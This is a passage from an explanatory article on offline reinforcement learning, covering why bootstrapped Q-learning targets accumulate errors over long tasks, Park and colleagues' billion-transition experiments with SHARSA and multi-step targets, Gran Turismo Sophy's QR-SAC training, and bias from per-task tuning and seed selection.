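Suppose the data contain one action in one state, which earns nothing and leads back to that state. The network always rates a second, unrecorded action 2% higher. If the target takes the maximum over actions and γ = 0.99, each target refresh multiplies the estimates by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. An estimate that starts at 1 passes 100 after about 470 refreshes, even though the exact backup is a contraction. An online agent would try the second action, and if it earned nothing, the new data would pull the estimate down.

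*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* notes that earlier researchers saw fitted Q-evaluation diverge offline because of poor estimates in the target. The method did not diverge in the paper's own runs, where its final value errors were at most 0.40 across five robots. The noisy datasets in those runs stayed fairly close to the policy under evaluation.

Offline algorithms usually restrict the actor. Park and colleagues used SAC+BC, which adds behavioural cloning (BC) to SAC by penalising the squared distance between the actor's action and the recorded one. Their critics also used a loss that keeps every estimate between 0 and 1, the range of true values in their tasks, so the estimates can be wrong but can't diverge.

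### Longer tasks

Park and colleagues asked whether more data would let offline RL solve long tasks. They generated up to 1 billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. The tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, two versions of the button puzzle and the humanoid maze. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact state information and excluded goals that required behaviour far from the data. The table shows the average success rate (%) over the last three tests:

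| Task | SAC+BC, 1 million transitions | SAC+BC, 100 million | SAC+BC with multi-step targets, 100 million | SHARSA, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 17 | 19 | 71 | 96 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 9 | 14 | 21 | 64 |
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 36 | 91 | 53 |

SHARSA, the paper's own method, combines multi-step value targets with a policy that first picks a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. Even SHARSA didn't always benefit from more data. On the cubes, its success rate fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with 1 billion.

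On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC trained with a billion transitions had an average success rate of 16% over the five goals, with a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. It reached the first goal in 79% of attempts and never reached the others. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, smaller learning rates, slower target updates and five times more training didn't solve the problem across the four tasks. The same algorithms generally did well on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so a faulty implementation is an unlikely explanation.

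Park and colleagues argue that errors in bootstrapped targets build up over long tasks. They tested this on a "combination lock", a row of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the true value of the correct action is known exactly. They compared DQN with one-step targets to DQN with 64-step targets, using data that covered every state-action pair evenly.

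The two versions had similar errors against their training targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal. Changing the network size, learning rate or target update rate helped little.

The discount in this test is 1, so the sup-norm proof shows only that the exact backup doesn't increase errors. If every backup added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the estimate 4,096 steps from the goal would be off by about 410 with one-step targets and by 6.4 with 64-step targets. Discounting limits this buildup but doesn't remove it. At the discount of 0.999 that Park and colleagues used on the robot tasks, the error floor is 1,000 times the error per backup with one-step targets and about 20 times with 50-step targets.

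*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a set of personal research notes, describes a small independent test that supports the same conclusion. The test used Q-learning on a 64-state chain with a network that could represent Q* almost exactly. Over five seeds, the errors grew as the discount approached 1.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might still let one-step DQN find the optimal policy. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that one-step learning scales poorly, not that it can't converge. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) says that TD learning has a convergence guarantee but that errors in its targets often accumulate. The guarantee holds under conditions that offline deep RL doesn't meet, such as a table of values or a linear approximator with on-policy data.

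A drawback of multi-step targets is that they include the rewards of the recorded actions even when those actions were poor. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can make optimal and suboptimal policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data. For example, a learner that scores ten-step segments only by the rewards inside them can't distinguish two routes that first differ at step eleven. The paper presents this as a limit on when shortening the horizon is safe, and acknowledges that shortening it often helps in practice.

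*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) tries to use long trajectories without this bias. The optimal value of a state-action pair is at least the expected reward over any number of recorded steps plus the discounted optimal value at the end. The method penalises estimates that violate this inequality, and it outperformed both one-step and multi-step TD on locomotion and manipulation tasks. The inequality holds only on average, so applying it to single samples introduces a bias in random environments. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) instead uses divide and conquer to build long-range values from shorter stretches. If each round doubles the length, 12 rounds cover 4,096 steps.

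### A racing agent in a commercial game

Gran Turismo Sophy, an AI driver in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo 7, learned to race with quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), a variant of SAC. According to Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality*, Sophy is now a permanent feature of the game, and Sony AI (2025) announced version 2.1 in March 2025.

QR-SAC's critics predict quantiles of the return instead of only its mean. Its targets include several steps of real reward, and its actor uses the smaller of two critics' estimates. In the controlled experiments, multi-step targets reduced soft divergence, and taking the smaller estimate reduced overestimation. Sophy's success can't show how much each of the three features contributed.

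In his 2025 post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park asks for real-world successes of off-policy RL, and of one-step TD in particular, on the scale of AlphaGo or large language models. Sophy is an off-policy success in a commercial product, but it uses multi-step targets, so it isn't evidence for one-step learning.

A game also needs only one set of weights that drives well. The developers can take those weights from any point in training, whether or not training converged.

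### Tuning and unpublished failures

Players see only the finished version of Gran Turismo Sophy. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On*, team member Wurman recalls that it took a year and a half to get from an agent that struggled to stay on the track to one that could beat the best human players. Researchers rarely publish failed runs, so the published record makes training look more reliable than it is. The paper by Park and colleagues is an exception because it lists fixes that didn't work.

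Park and colleagues tuned the strength of the SAC+BC penalty separately for each task, choosing values from 0.1 for the humanoid maze to 10 for the cubes. They also used the minimum of two critics for the cubes and puzzles but the average for the maze. The success rates therefore reflect settings chosen to suit each task. Someone with a new task doesn't know those settings in advance, and in offline RL on a real system may be unable to test the candidates safely.

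*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) separates the effect of seeds from the effect of settings for four offline algorithms that learn to reach goals. The average variance across seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points in success rate, which was too small to explain the main differences in how wide a range of settings each algorithm worked in. The paper recommends reporting that range alongside the best score.

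When the setting with the highest score is chosen, that score is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and seeds alone give each result a standard deviation of 6 points. The best of the 20 will score about 11 points above its true level on average. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias, but doesn't show how often the algorithm fails at other settings.
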